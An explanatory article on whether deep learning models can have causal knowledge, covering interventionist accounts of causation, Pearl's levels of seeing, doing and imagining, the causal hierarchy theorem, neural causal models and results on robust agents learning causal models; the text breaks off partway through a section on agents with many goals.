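# Can deep learning models have causal knowledge?

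## Background on neural networks, causation and knowledge

A deep learning model, or neural network, is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets so that the function's outputs fit data. Doctors, weather forecasters and biologists use such models to make predictions, and the models behind chatbots answer questions about cause and effect fluently. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether any of these models can have causal knowledge, meaning knowledge of what causes what.

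Suppose a neural network predicts lung cancer well from medical records. For each patient, the input is a list of facts such as age, smoking history, earlier illnesses and perhaps a doctor's note that tobacco has stained the patient's fingers. The output is a probability that the patient will have lung cancer within ten years. Smokers get higher probabilities than non-smokers, and patients with stained fingers also tend to get higher probabilities than patients without. A doctor who looks at the same records also knows that smoking causes lung cancer and that stained fingers do not. For the network to know this too, it would need to do more than predict well, because stained fingers also predict the disease.

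### How a network learns from data

In *The many faces of deep learning*, Vicente (2019) divides any machine learning method into data, a model, a cost function and a method of optimisation. In the example, the data are the records of past patients and their outcomes. These data are observational because the hospital recorded who smoked and who fell ill without assigning anyone to smoke.

The model is a chain of simple functions. The computer first turns a patient's record into a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces any negative sum with zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, using its own weights, and so on until the last layer produces a single probability. The weights start out random, so the probabilities are useless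 at first.

The cost function, more often called the loss, measures how wrong an output was. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome. For a patient who developed cancer, the loss is about 0.1 if the network had put the chance of cancer at 0.9, and about 2.3 if it had put the chance at 0.1. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights. For every weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss over a batch of patients. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this with the next batch, often many thousands of times.

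Training produces an estimate of P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y given an observed input X. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) stress in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* that this estimate holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. A vision system that learned to recognise cows in their usual surroundings may miss a cow on a beach. Researchers call such a change between training and use a distribution shift.

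The training procedure doesn't mark any input as a cause. The stains add little to the prediction when patients report their smoking honestly, but they improve it when many patients understate how much they smoke. Gradient descent will then make the output depend on the stains because that lowers the loss.

A language model is a network that learns from text. It takes a sequence of words or pieces of words and gives a probability for each item that could come next. Nobody has to label the data, since the text already contains the item that comes next. After "smoking causes lung", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "cancer". Vicente describes an early and very simple network of this kind, with a single hidden layer. Next-word training gave similar weights to words that occur in similar contexts, and therefore to words with similar meanings, although nobody had supplied the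 meanings. Chatbot developers first train a model to predict the next word, then train it further on sample answers and on rewards for good ones.

The hospital's network therefore gets its information about smoking from patient data, while the language model gets it from sentences, many of them written by people who had already worked out that smoking causes cancer.

### What a cause is

The philosopher James Woodward defends interventionism, an account of causation set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. A falling barometer needle is a good predictor of storms, but it does not cause them. Air pressure governs both the needle and the weather, so pushing the needle down would not bring on a storm.

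Not every way of changing X counts as an intervention. Woodward gives four conditions, which come out as follows for smoking and lung cancer:

- The intervention alone settles whether a person smokes, so that habit, stress and advertising no longer have any influence on it.
- It does not affect lung cancer by any route except through smoking. A programme that got people to quit and also cleared asbestos from their homes would fail here.
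- Nothing that brings the intervention about affects lung cancer by another route. A doctor who offered the programme only to people with clean air at home would break this condition.
- It leaves the other causes of lung cancer as they were, apart from those that lie on the path from smoking to the disease, such as tar in the lungs.

An experiment that assigned people by coin toss to smoke or not would come close to meeting all four conditions, but it would be unethical. The conditions do not mention human beings, so a natural event can count as an intervention if it has the right causal history. The moon's gravity causes the tides even though nobody can adjust the moon.

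Critics have long objected that this sort of account is circular, since intervening on something means causing it to change. Woodward grants that interventionism does not reduce causation to anything non-causal. He replies that an investigator can find out whether X causes Y by relying on knowledge of other causal relations, without assuming that X causes Y. If that were impossible, it would be hard to see how anyone learns from experiments.

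Interventionists also distinguish several meanings of "cause". Suppose smoking promoted a disease by one route and prevented it by another, and the two effects cancelled exactly. Intervening on smoking alone would then not change the rate of the disease, so smoking would not be a total cause of it. Smoking could still be a direct cause, if changing it made a difference while further interventions held every other variable fixed. Interventionists also distinguish claims about types of event, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about particular cases, such as "Jones' smoking caused his lung cancer". The second claim can be false even when the first is true.

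Other philosophers understand causation differently, and the choice of theory affects how much a network would have to learn. Regularity theorists hold that causation is a form of regular connection between distinct things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists probability-raising theories, which hold that a cause raises the probability of its effect in a special way, and counterfactual theories, such as David Lewis's, which hold that the effect would not have happened without the cause. Probability-raising theories and counterfactual theories, which include interventionism, share the idea that a cause makes a difference to its effect, usually called "difference-making".

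Mechanism theories require a physical connection instead. In Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe's version, a continuous process must carry energy or some other conserved quantity from cause to effect. On that view, a gardener who fails to water a plant does not cause its death. Interventionists say the gardener does, because watering would have saved it. The dispute matters in medicine, for example. Woodward (2023), in *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, acknowledges that someone might prefer to explain the claim that a treatment causes recovery by underlying laws and mechanisms. If causes are regularities of the right kind, a network that had captured those regularities would have captured the causes, but if causes are mechanisms, the network would need some information about what tobacco smoke does to lung cells.

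### Structural causal models and Pearl's three levels

A structural causal model expresses causal claims as equations. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen define it as a set of equations, one for each variable, together with a probability distribution over chance terms. Each equation computes its variable from the variable's direct causes and a chance term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. With S for smoking, F for stained fingers and C for cancer, the example needs three equations: S := U_S, F := f(S, U_F) and C := g(S, U_C). The sign ":=" means that the right side produces the left, so one cannot rearrange the equation as in ordinary algebra.

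To represent an intervention on a variable, one replaces its equation with a constant. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(F = 1) for this. Intervening on F does not change C, because F does not appear in the equation for C. Intervening on S changes an input to both of the other equations.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Doing covers questions such as "What if we ban cigarettes?" Imagining covers questions about alternatives to what happened, as when a smoker asks how things would be now if he had not smoked for the past two years.

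Some invented figures illustrate the difference between seeing and doing. Of 10,000 people, 2,500 smoke, and 250 of these get lung cancer. Of the 7,500 who do not smoke, 75 get it. Among the smokers, 2,000 have stained fingers, as do 300 non-smokers, for reasons such as work with dyes. The stains have no effect on anyone's health. Among the 2,300 people with stained fingers, one should therefore expect 203 cases, so P(C | F = 1), the probability of cancer on seeing stains, is 8.8 per cent. Among the other 7,700, one should expect 122 cases, or 1.6 per cent. If everybody's fingers were dyed, there would still be 325 cases in 10,000, so P(C | do(F = 1)) is 3.25 per cent. The rate would be the same if everybody scrubbed their fingers clean.

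Counterfactual reasoning takes more than predicting the effect of an intervention, because it has to use what actually happened in the case at hand. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give an example in which an outcome Y equals three times X plus a chance term that averages zero. In one case X was 2 and Y was 6.5. Finding what Y would have been if X had been 1 starts with inferring the chance term from these values, which must have been 0.5. The equation for X is then replaced with X := 1, and computing Y again with the same chance term gives 3.5. Someone who set X to 1 in a new case could predict only that Y would be 3 on average. No one can observe the 3.5, because X was not 1 in that case, so some writers consider counterfactuals unscientific.

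Pearl placed deep learning on the lowest level, with ordinary curve-fitting. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still lists supervised and unsupervised learning there, and puts multi-armed bandits, programs that learn by trying out actions, on the second level. According to Pearl, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. A theorem restated in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) supports him by showing that two causal models can agree at one level and differ at the next. How much this settles about what a particular network can learn is disputed.

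### What it takes to know something

Philosophers who ask what knowledge is usually mean knowledge that something is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) opens with the traditional analysis, on which a person knows that smoking causes lung cancer if it is true that smoking causes lung cancer, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Truth is required because nobody can know what is false. The person must believe the claim outright, not just think it fairly likely. Justification rules out luck, so someone who picked up the belief from a horoscope would be right but would not know that smoking causes lung cancer.

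Philosophers largely disagree about what justification is. Internalists think it depends wholly on the believer's own states, such as their evidence. Process reliabilists think a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs, even if the believer can't defend it. This difference matters a good deal when judging a machine that has an excellent record but no evident grasp of the reasons for its outputs.

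Most philosophers also doubt that the three conditions are enough. The eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara described travellers who mistake a mirage for water and happen to find water under a rock when they reach the spot. Their belief was true and they had reason for it, yet they seem not to have known that water was there. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in 1963.

Philosophers have also challenged the belief condition. Colin Radford imagined a quiz contestant who answers many questions correctly, including the date of Queen Elizabeth's death, while convinced that he is only guessing. Radford thought the man knows the date without believing it. Some philosophers also recognise a lightweight sense of "know" that requires only true belief, as when a teacher counts how many pupils know the capital of Austria. Knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, may be a different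 kind of knowledge.

Causal knowledge also requires knowing what would follow from an intervention. Someone who agrees that smoking causes lung cancer, but expects scrubbing the stains off a smoker's fingers to protect them as well as quitting would, has missed most of what that claim means.

### Three questions and three answers

Tree rings carry information about past rainfall. A climatologist can find out how much it rained by counting and measuring the rings, but the tree does not know. These facts are easy to tell apart for a tree, but people often confuse the corresponding questions about neural networks, namely whether a network carries information about something, whether a researcher can extract that information, and whether the network knows it.

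One question is whether the network carries information about causal structure, meaning which variables depend on which in its target system, the part of the world that the model is about (here, patients and their illnesses). A second is whether the network knows anything. A third is whether people can gain causal knowledge by using it. The answer to the third can be yes even if the answers to the first two are no. The hospital's network might give high numbers to patients with some item in their records that no doctor had thought relevant, and a clinical trial might then show that the item is a cause. The researchers would have learned about a cause from a network that had picked up only a correlation.

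The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) describes a real medical model that predicts schizophrenia, attention-deficit disorder, severe diabetes and much else more accurately than its competitors, but is also more opaque. Scientists who use it seem to have chosen accuracy at the expense of understanding. Whether they really have depends on the scientists and their evidence as much as on the model.

Writers give three kinds of answer to the question of how a learned model relates to human knowledge. The model may be a knower, which has causal knowledge of its own in roughly the sense that a doctor does. It may be a record, like a medical library, which stores and returns what researchers wrote while the knowledge remains theirs. Or it may be an instrument like a microscope, which has no knowledge and contains no one's findings, but which people can use to find things out. The answer may differ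 between networks and between uses of the same network. A language model that has learned from a century of writing about tobacco is most easily seen as a record. That description fits the hospital's network less well, because it learned only from patients' records, which nowhere stated that smoking causes cancer.

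## Why observed data alone do not reveal causes

Sceptics argue that the hospital's network could not have learned that smoking causes lung cancer, no matter how many patients' records went into its training. The records fit more than one account of what causes what, and the network had nothing else to learn from. In steps, the argument is:

1. A network trained to predict learns, at best, the probability distribution of the observations in its training data.
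2. Any such distribution is compatible with several causal structures, which disagree about what would happen under an intervention.
3. If everything a network has learned fits several structures equally well, it has not learned which of them is the true one.
4. So a network trained to predict has not learned which causal structure is the true one.

Pearl gave the argument its best-known form. He calls this kind of learning "model-blind", because it fits a function to data without any model of how the data came about, and he puts deep learning "side by side with textbook curve-fitting exercises". Some researchers had objected that curve-fitting only tries to maximise fit, whereas deep learning also tries to avoid over-fitting, or matching the accidents of the training data. Pearl replies that the choice of objective makes no difference, because a system that optimises some property of the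 observed data without reference to the world outside them stays at the level of seeing. His example is a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. Its sales records may include times when the price was that high, but market conditions may have been different then, so customers might react differently to a new rise.

Pearl also compares model-blind learning to Babylonian astronomy. The Babylonians predicted events in the sky more accurately than the Greeks did, but a Greek, Eratosthenes, measured the radius of the Earth. Pearl attributes this to the Greeks' speculation about what the heavens and the Earth were like.

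### Three models that fit the same data

Suppose a network sees many pairs of values, X and Y, each of them 0 or 1, and learns to predict Y from X. The pairs could come from any of these models:

- Model A: X is a fair coin, and Y copies X with probability 0.9.
- Model B: Y is a fair coin, and X copies Y with probability 0.9.
- Model C: A hidden fair coin U fixes X, and Y copies U with probability 0.9. X and Y have no effect on each other.

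In all three models, X and Y are both 1 in 45 per cent of pairs, both 0 in another 45 per cent, and different in the remaining 10 per cent. Therefore P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. A perfectly trained network outputs 0.9 when X is 1 and 0.1 when X is 0. Its average loss is about 0.33 whichever model produced the pairs, and no network can achieve a lower one. Gradient descent adjusts the weights using only the pairs, so it can't favour the true model over the other two.

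The models differ once someone intervenes:

| Probability | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y=1, on seeing X=1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y=1, on setting X=1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X=1, on setting Y=1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Setting X to 1 in model A leaves the rule by which Y copies X in place, so Y is still 1 nine times out of ten. In model B, the intervention overrides the rule by which X copies Y, and Y remains a fair coin. In model C, the intervention stops X from copying the hidden coin, but Y still copies it, so setting X has no effect on Y. If the network's 0.9 is used to predict Y after setting X to 1, the prediction is right for model A and badly wrong for the other two. Even a million more observed pairs would not reveal the error.

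The observations narrow the answer a little. X and Y are both 1 in 45 per cent of cases, and X is 1 and Y is 0 in another 5 per cent. Setting X to 1 would change nothing in these cases, because X is already 1. The observations don't show what Y would be in the other 50 per cent if X were set to 1, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95.

Experiments are similarly limited in what they can reveal about counterfactuals. Let X be whether a patient takes a drug, Y whether the patient recovers, and U a fair coin flip independent of X. In one model, Y = U, so the drug does nothing. In another, Y = X XOR U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. In both models, half the patients recover whether everyone or no one takes the drug, so a clinical trial of any size could not distinguish them.

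Suppose a patient took the drug and did not recover. If Y = U, her coin was 0, and she would not have recovered without the drug either. If Y = X XOR U, her coin was 1, and she would have recovered without the drug. In this second model, the drug changes every patient's outcome, helping half of them and harming the other half.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that cases like these are typical. The proof covers all structural causal models without causal loops over a given finite set of observed variables, each with finitely many possible values. The models may include hidden common causes.

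For a given causal model, doing collapses to seeing if every model that agrees with it on all observational probabilities also agrees with it on all the effects of interventions. Imagining collapses to doing if every model that agrees with it on all the effects of interventions also agrees with it on all counterfactuals. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the set of models for which either collapse occurs has Lebesgue measure zero, in a suitable encoding that treats models as the same when they agree on all counterfactuals.

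Lebesgue measure is the ordinary notion of length, area and volume, extended to any number of dimensions. The encoding represents each class of models as a point in a space, and the set of points where a collapse occurs has zero volume. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has probability zero of having a collapse. Similarly, a dart thrown at random at a square board has probability zero of landing exactly on the diagonal, although the diagonal contains infinitely many points. The levels stay distinct "almost always" in this sense, which allows for exceptions. In one exception given by Bareinboim and colleagues, X is a fair coin and Y always equals X. The results of interventions then determine all the counterfactuals, because no chance remains in how Y responds to X.

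The only exceptions are for the step from doing to imagining. Observations alone are never enough to answer every question about doing. If the variables depend on one another, a hidden common cause of them all can produce the same observations without any of them affecting any other, much as in model C. If they are independent, one variable can still affect another in a way that the observations do not show.

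The volume of the exceptions may hardly matter, since nature doesn't draw causal models at random. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version of the theorem that doesn't depend on volume. They show that the cases in which experiments settle all counterfactuals are "meagre", or negligible in a topological sense. So no statistical test could verify an assumption strong enough to justify counterfactual conclusions in general, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment and knowledge of the time order of all the variables. They count an assumption as verifiable if some series of tests rarely accepts it when it is false and, when it is true, accepts it with a probability that approaches 1 as data accumulate.

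### What networks can express and what they can learn

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a large enough neural network would find the right causal model by itself, given that large networks can approximate practically any function. To do this, it defines a neural causal model, which is a structural causal model in which a separate neural network computes each variable from its direct causes and from random numbers between 0 and 1.

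They proved that for every structural causal model of the kind described above, some neural causal model matches it exactly on observations, interventions and counterfactuals. They also proved that the causal hierarchy theorem still holds when the candidate models are all neural, so for almost every true model, there are neural causal models that fit the observations perfectly but get the effects of interventions wrong.

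A programmer could train a network on the pairs above to compute Y from X, as in model A, or X from Y, as in model B. Both networks would fit the pairs equally well, and the programmer would have chosen the direction of causation before seeing any data. An ordinary predictive network is even less help with the causal question, because it has no separate equation for X that one could replace with a constant.

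### How well the premises hold up

A network trained to predict learns something close to the distribution of its observations, so whether it learns causal effects depends on how those observations were produced. If a coin toss had assigned X in every training pair, P(Y | X) would equal P(Y | do(X)), and the same network with the same loss would learn the effect of X on Y. Training a network to predict therefore does not prevent it from learning about causes. In a passage from *The Book of Why* that Xia and colleagues quote, Pearl denies that deep learning systems can answer questions about interventions if they lack a causal model and all their data are observational. The condition on data matters for language models, for example, because their training text includes reports of experiments.

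*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model trained on a fixed body of text learns P(Y | X), the probability of Y when X is observed, while a system that takes actions as inputs and predicts the next state of its environment has a form better suited to learning P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y when X is brought about by intervention. The paper acknowledges that such a system may still learn spurious correlations if its training data come only from passive observation, which suggests that the data matter more than the system's design.

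They also tested agents trained by trial and error and language models on a game whose rules they wrote in ordinary language. The agents won about 79 per cent of games and the language models about 11 per cent. But the agents had direct access to the state of the game while the language models had only text, so the gap is weak evidence about whether prediction prevents causal learning.

The theorem supports the claim that several causal structures can fit the same observations, but observations don't fit every structure equally well. Suppose X and Y are independent coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1, and Z is 1 if either flip is 1. X and Y are unrelated overall, but they become related once Z is known, because if Z is 1 and X is 0, Y must be 1. A chain in which X affects Z and Z affects Y usually produces the opposite pattern, with X and Y related overall but unrelated once Z is known.

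Patterns like these can rule out some structures, assuming no hidden common causes and a faithful model. Faithfulness means roughly that variables are never independent because of an exact cancellation. Assuming faithfulness would exclude the XOR model, where the drug affects every patient but shows no correlation with recovery. Pearl counts causal discovery from such patterns among his field's achievements and says it can sometimes narrow down the candidate models enough to answer a causal question.

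Observed data often leave some ambiguity about which variables cause which. Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain from X through Z to Y with the reverse chain from Y through Z to X. If each link passes on the wrong value one time in ten, the two chains produce the same observations and patterns of independence. But setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.82 in the first chain and 0.5 in the reverse chain.

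The weakest part of the argument is the step from "fits equally well" to "has not learned". If a neural causal model arranged like model A is trained in a world that is also like model A, it will have the right structure, but the data do not support that structure. The model is right by luck, as Dharmottara's travellers were about the water.

If a training method favoured simple models and true causal structures tended to be simple, the method's successes would not be due to luck alone. But the observations alone could not establish that true causal structures tend to be simple.

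The argument also applies to people. An epidemiologist who had only the same pairs of values could not choose between the three models either. In practice, epidemiologists have a great deal of other information, and they make assumptions.

### Assumptions that identify causes

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright sums this up as "no causes in, no causes out". Statisticians broadly agree. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. An effect is identified when the data and assumptions together leave only one possible value for it.

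Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary drug that is harmful on average. If everyone had to take it, 25 per cent would survive, and if nobody could, 40 per cent would. Yet in the observed data, 74 per cent of the patients who take it survive, against 32 per cent of those who don't. This is because doctors mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, who in this population have a natural resistance to the disease. Inferring causes from such data requires further assumptions, and the most direct is a known causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects.

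Suppose a researcher knows that doctors decide on the basis of blood pressure, Z, and nothing else that bears on survival. The effect then follows from the observations by the formula

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z=z) P(Z=z),

where the sum runs over the values of Z. About 24 per cent of patients have high blood pressure, and all of these survive if they take the drug. Of the other 76 per cent, only 1.6 per cent survive if they take it. Weighting the two survival rates by the size of each group gives the correct 25 per cent.

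A neural network can estimate the probabilities in this formula, and Pearl says that deep learning excels at this sort of estimation. But the researcher has to supply the graph. If the graph has an arrow between every two variables, as when Z affects both X and Y and X affects Y, no observations of those variables could be evidence against it. If the doctors also had private information about who was resistant, the formula would give a wrong answer, and the error would not be detectable from the data.

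Xia and colleagues built the causal graph into the network. Each part of their neural causal model receives only the inputs that the graph allows. After training the model on observations, one replaces the equation for X with a constant and computes the effect. They proved that this gives the right answer whenever the graph and the observational distribution identify the effect, which they always do if there are no hidden common causes.

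For other cases, Xia and colleagues proposed a test. A computer trains two copies of the model to fit the data, pushing one towards the largest possible effect and the other towards the smallest. The effect is identified only if both copies give the same value. For the pairs above, if the graph allowed both an effect of X on Y and a hidden common cause, perfectly trained copies would give 0.95 and 0.45. The method was supported by simulations on eight graphs, with the effect identifiable in four of them. Xia and colleagues did not test whether the graph was right.

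Researchers can also make assumptions about the form of the equations. Ibeling and Icard cite a result that observational data alone determine the whole model if it is linear, has no hidden common causes, and has chance terms that do not follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. For example, if Y is twice X plus a chance term that is equally likely to take any value in some range, one can also write X as a multiple of Y plus a remainder. But the remainder will not be independent of Y, which shows that X causes Y rather than the reverse. If X and the chance term were both normally distributed, one could not tell the direction from the data.

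### Independent mechanisms and causal representation learning

A third kind of assumption concerns how causal systems change. According to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, the process that produces each variable from its causes is a separate module, which does not influence the others or carry information about them. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) adds the hypothesis that a change in conditions usually alters only a few of these modules. If this holds, data from several environments can help reveal which variable causes which.

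Suppose that in a second environment the coin in each of the three models has an 80 per cent chance of coming up 1. In model A, P(Y=1 | X=1) stays at 0.9, because the rule by which Y copies X has not changed. In model B, it rises to 0.97. If the observed probability is still 0.9, the second environment rules out model B. It does not distinguish A from C, where the probability also stays at 0.9 because X is an exact copy of the hidden coin.

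Data from an environment that disturbed X directly would distinguish the models. If all coins were fair again and X took its value from its own coin half the time, P(Y=1 | X=1) would drop to 0.7 in model C and stay at 0.9 in model A. This test still assumes that the disturbance didn't change the rule for Y, because model A could also produce 0.7 if Y had become a less reliable copy of X.

All these methods assume that someone has already chosen the variables. A network that learns from photographs has only pixels, and no single pixel causes much. Researchers in causal representation learning try to find high-level causal variables in such low-level data. Schölkopf and colleagues want to use weak, general assumptions in place of a graph supplied by an expert. One such assumption is that mechanisms are modular and stay the same across tasks and environments. A network that had found the right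 modules should need few examples to adapt to a new environment, because it could keep most of them and retrain only those that had changed.

Finding the variables adds further ambiguity. Someone could describe the pairs above using X and a new variable W, which is 1 when X and Y differ. W is 1 in 10 per cent of cases regardless of X, so in these terms the data look like flips of two unrelated coins. X and W together still determine Y, but the correlation that needed a causal explanation has disappeared. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that the appropriate level of detail for the variables depends on the tasks and on which interventions are possible. They accept the sceptical argument that passive data are insufficient, and their programme aims to find the mildest additions that would make up the difference.

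### Vallverdú's reply to Pearl

Vallverdú (2020), in *Approximate and Situated Causality in Deep Learning*, considers deep learning to be driven more by context than by data, because people choose the data, evaluate the results and decide what to do next. He therefore rejects the description of it as blind. He thinks it gives researchers approximate causal knowledge, tied to the standards of the community that uses it, and that no human science has anything better. He also doubts that counterfactuals are as important as Pearl claims, since people can reason counterfactually from a mistaken theory and reach mistaken conclusions.

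Vallverdú's main case is epidemiology, where many researchers have avoided the word "cause" and used "determinants" instead. He quotes Austin Bradford Hill, who declined in 1965 to discuss what causation means. Vallverdú also describes how, in 1958, the statistician R. A. Fisher dismissed the link between smoking and lung cancer as a false correlation, despite strong evidence. He concludes that causal judgements depend on the field and on the people who make them.

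Vallverdú is right that people supply much of the context in which a network is used, which can include the assumptions needed to identify a causal effect. But Pearl would be unlikely to object, since he calls for combining data with models. If people supply those assumptions, the causal knowledge would belong to the researchers, or to the researchers and the network together, with the network as their instrument.

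The appeal to approximation is less convincing. An approximation usually improves with more data, but in models B and C the network's 0.9 stays just as far from the true 0.5 however much data it gets. Hill also offers little support for the argument. The question he called decisive was whether changing some feature of the environment would influence how often the disease occurs, which is a question about an intervention, whatever one calls it. Fisher was in effect proposing something like model C, with an unknown factor behind both smoking and cancer. He may have been stubborn, but the correlation alone could not have proved him wrong.

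### What the theorem leaves open

According to the causal hierarchy theorem, no method can correctly infer the effects of interventions from observational data alone for every possible true model. Larger networks and better loss functions don't change this, because they add no information about which model produced the data. If the hospital's network had only the hospital's records and no built-in assumptions, its accurate predictions could not justify concluding that smoking causes lung cancer.

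Bareinboim and colleagues warn against treating the theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible, and much of their paper is about assumptions that make it possible. The theorem also does not rule out learning about causes from actions or from data gathered under varied conditions. It concerns what a body of data determines, so researchers have to examine a particular trained network to find out which structure it contains.

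## How a network could learn causes from actions and varied data

Suppose someone dyes every patient's fingers and adds a note about it to the hospital network's input. A network that had learned only that stains go with cancer would overestimate the risk. To stay accurate, it would have to ignore the stains when given this note. It would also have to lower its estimates when given a note that a programme had kept everyone from smoking. If its predictions stayed accurate after every possible note of this kind, the network would seem to have learned what causes what.

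Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that does well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data.

### Low regret under many interventions

An agent, for this purpose, is anything that makes decisions in order to raise some score, called its utility. The hospital's network qualifies, with its probability as the decision and low loss as the aim. A policy is a rule that takes whatever the agent observes to a decision. Regret is the amount of expected utility that the agent loses by not following the best policy:

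δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy].

If the best policy would earn 10 points per patient on average and the agent's policy earns 8, the regret is 2.

The theorem has these conditions:

- The shifts are local interventions. Each one sets a variable to a fixed value, or changes its value by a rule that takes no account of other variables, such as adding 1 or swapping yes and no. They also include mixtures, where one intervention applies to a share of the cases and another to the rest.
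- The agent's regret stays below some bound for all these interventions on all the variables in the environment, even those that it can't observe.
- The variables include all their own common causes.
- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that its utility depends on. A diagnosis meets this condition, but steering a car does not.
- No single policy is best whatever the environment is like.

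If these conditions hold, then in almost all environments the agent's policies determine the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that influences utility. The recovered model is exact when regret is zero, and when regret is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it. The recovered graph may then miss weak causal links, but it contains no false ones.

"Almost all" means the same as in the causal hierarchy theorem, so the exceptions have zero volume. Richens and Everitt give an example in which changing X changes the spread of Y but not its average. An agent whose utility depends only on the average of Y could always ignore X.

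They also proved a converse, that anyone with the causal model can work out a low-regret policy for every such intervention and for any utility that depends on the same variables. They therefore call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model.

### Recovering a causal model from a doctor's choices

In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to give pain relief to patients who may have either of two diseases, X and Y. Nobody can observe the diseases directly, but treatments can change who has them, and the doctor adapts her decisions to each change. An observer can work out how the diseases are related by watching her decisions.

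In an invented example, the drug is worth 6 points after side effects to a patient with both diseases, −4 to a patient with one, and −5 to a patient with neither. Withholding it is worth 0. The diseases follow either model A from the previous section, in which Y copies X nine times out of ten, or model B, in which X copies Y. Without any intervention, the drug is worth 0.05 points on average in both models, so we can't tell from the doctor's decision which model is true.

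Suppose an intervention gave everyone X. No one would do this, but the theorem requires the agent to handle it. In model A, 90 per cent of people would then also have Y, and the drug would be worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 5 points on average. In model B, only half would have Y, and the drug would be worth 1 point. The doctor should prescribe it either way, so her decision still doesn't distinguish between the models.

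A mixed population separates the two models. If X is imposed on a share q of the population and the rest have neither disease, the drug's average value in model A is 5q − 5(1 − q), which is positive once q passes 0.5. In model B it is q − 5(1 − q), which is positive only once q passes 0.83. A doctor with zero regret changes her decision at these points. An observer who sees her switch at 0.5 can calculate from this that 90 per cent of the people with X imposed on them have Y.

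Three more tests settle the direction of causation:

| Intervention on a share q | Condition of the rest | Switch in model A | Switch in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets X | Neither disease | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Everyone gets Y | Neither disease | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Nobody has X | Both diseases | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Nobody has Y | Both diseases | 0.57 | 0.55 |

If the doctor switches as in model A, the observer can calculate that the probability of Y is 0.9 when everyone gets X and 0.1 when nobody has it, while the probability of X stays at 0.5 whatever happens to Y. The arrow must therefore run from X to Y. With more variables, the proof starts with those that affect utility directly and works backwards through their causes, using interventions that hold the other variables fixed.

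A doctor with some regret may switch early or late. If her regret never exceeds 1 point, her switch in the first test falls between 0.4 and 0.6 under model A and above 0.67 under model B, so the observer can still tell which model is true. If her regret can reach 2 points, a switch at 0.6 would fit both models.

Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables. It found the right direction in about 90 per cent of them, even when the agent's regret could reach 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions. Guessing would be right half the time. The agents were simulated by a program, not trained networks. The program calculated the better decision and, where the regret bound allowed, chose at random between the two. The simulation therefore tests the recovery method but does not show whether any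 network meets the theorem's conditions.

### How much the theorem demands

The theorem doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, because it allows the agent's policy to come from any data or assumptions. Richens and Everitt conclude that training on observations alone generally can't make a network this robust without further assumptions about how the data arose. So the theorem shows what a robust agent must have learned, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary training makes networks robust.

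The required robustness is also extreme, since no real network has to handle every possible intervention on every variable in its environment. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still have some causal knowledge, though less than the full graph, but their proofs don't cover this case.

Another objection, which is partly right, is that the theorem assumes much of what it concludes. An agent that responds correctly to every intervention can already answer many questions at Pearl's level of doing, so it is not very surprising that its responses contain a causal model. However, the observer sees only the agent's decisions, which depend on a single utility. It was not obvious that these would be enough to recover the causal relations among variables that neither the agent nor the observer can see.

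### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also considers an agent with many goals, but in one unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a series of subgoals, or a choice between several such series, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest series. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of reaching the goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

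They proved that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

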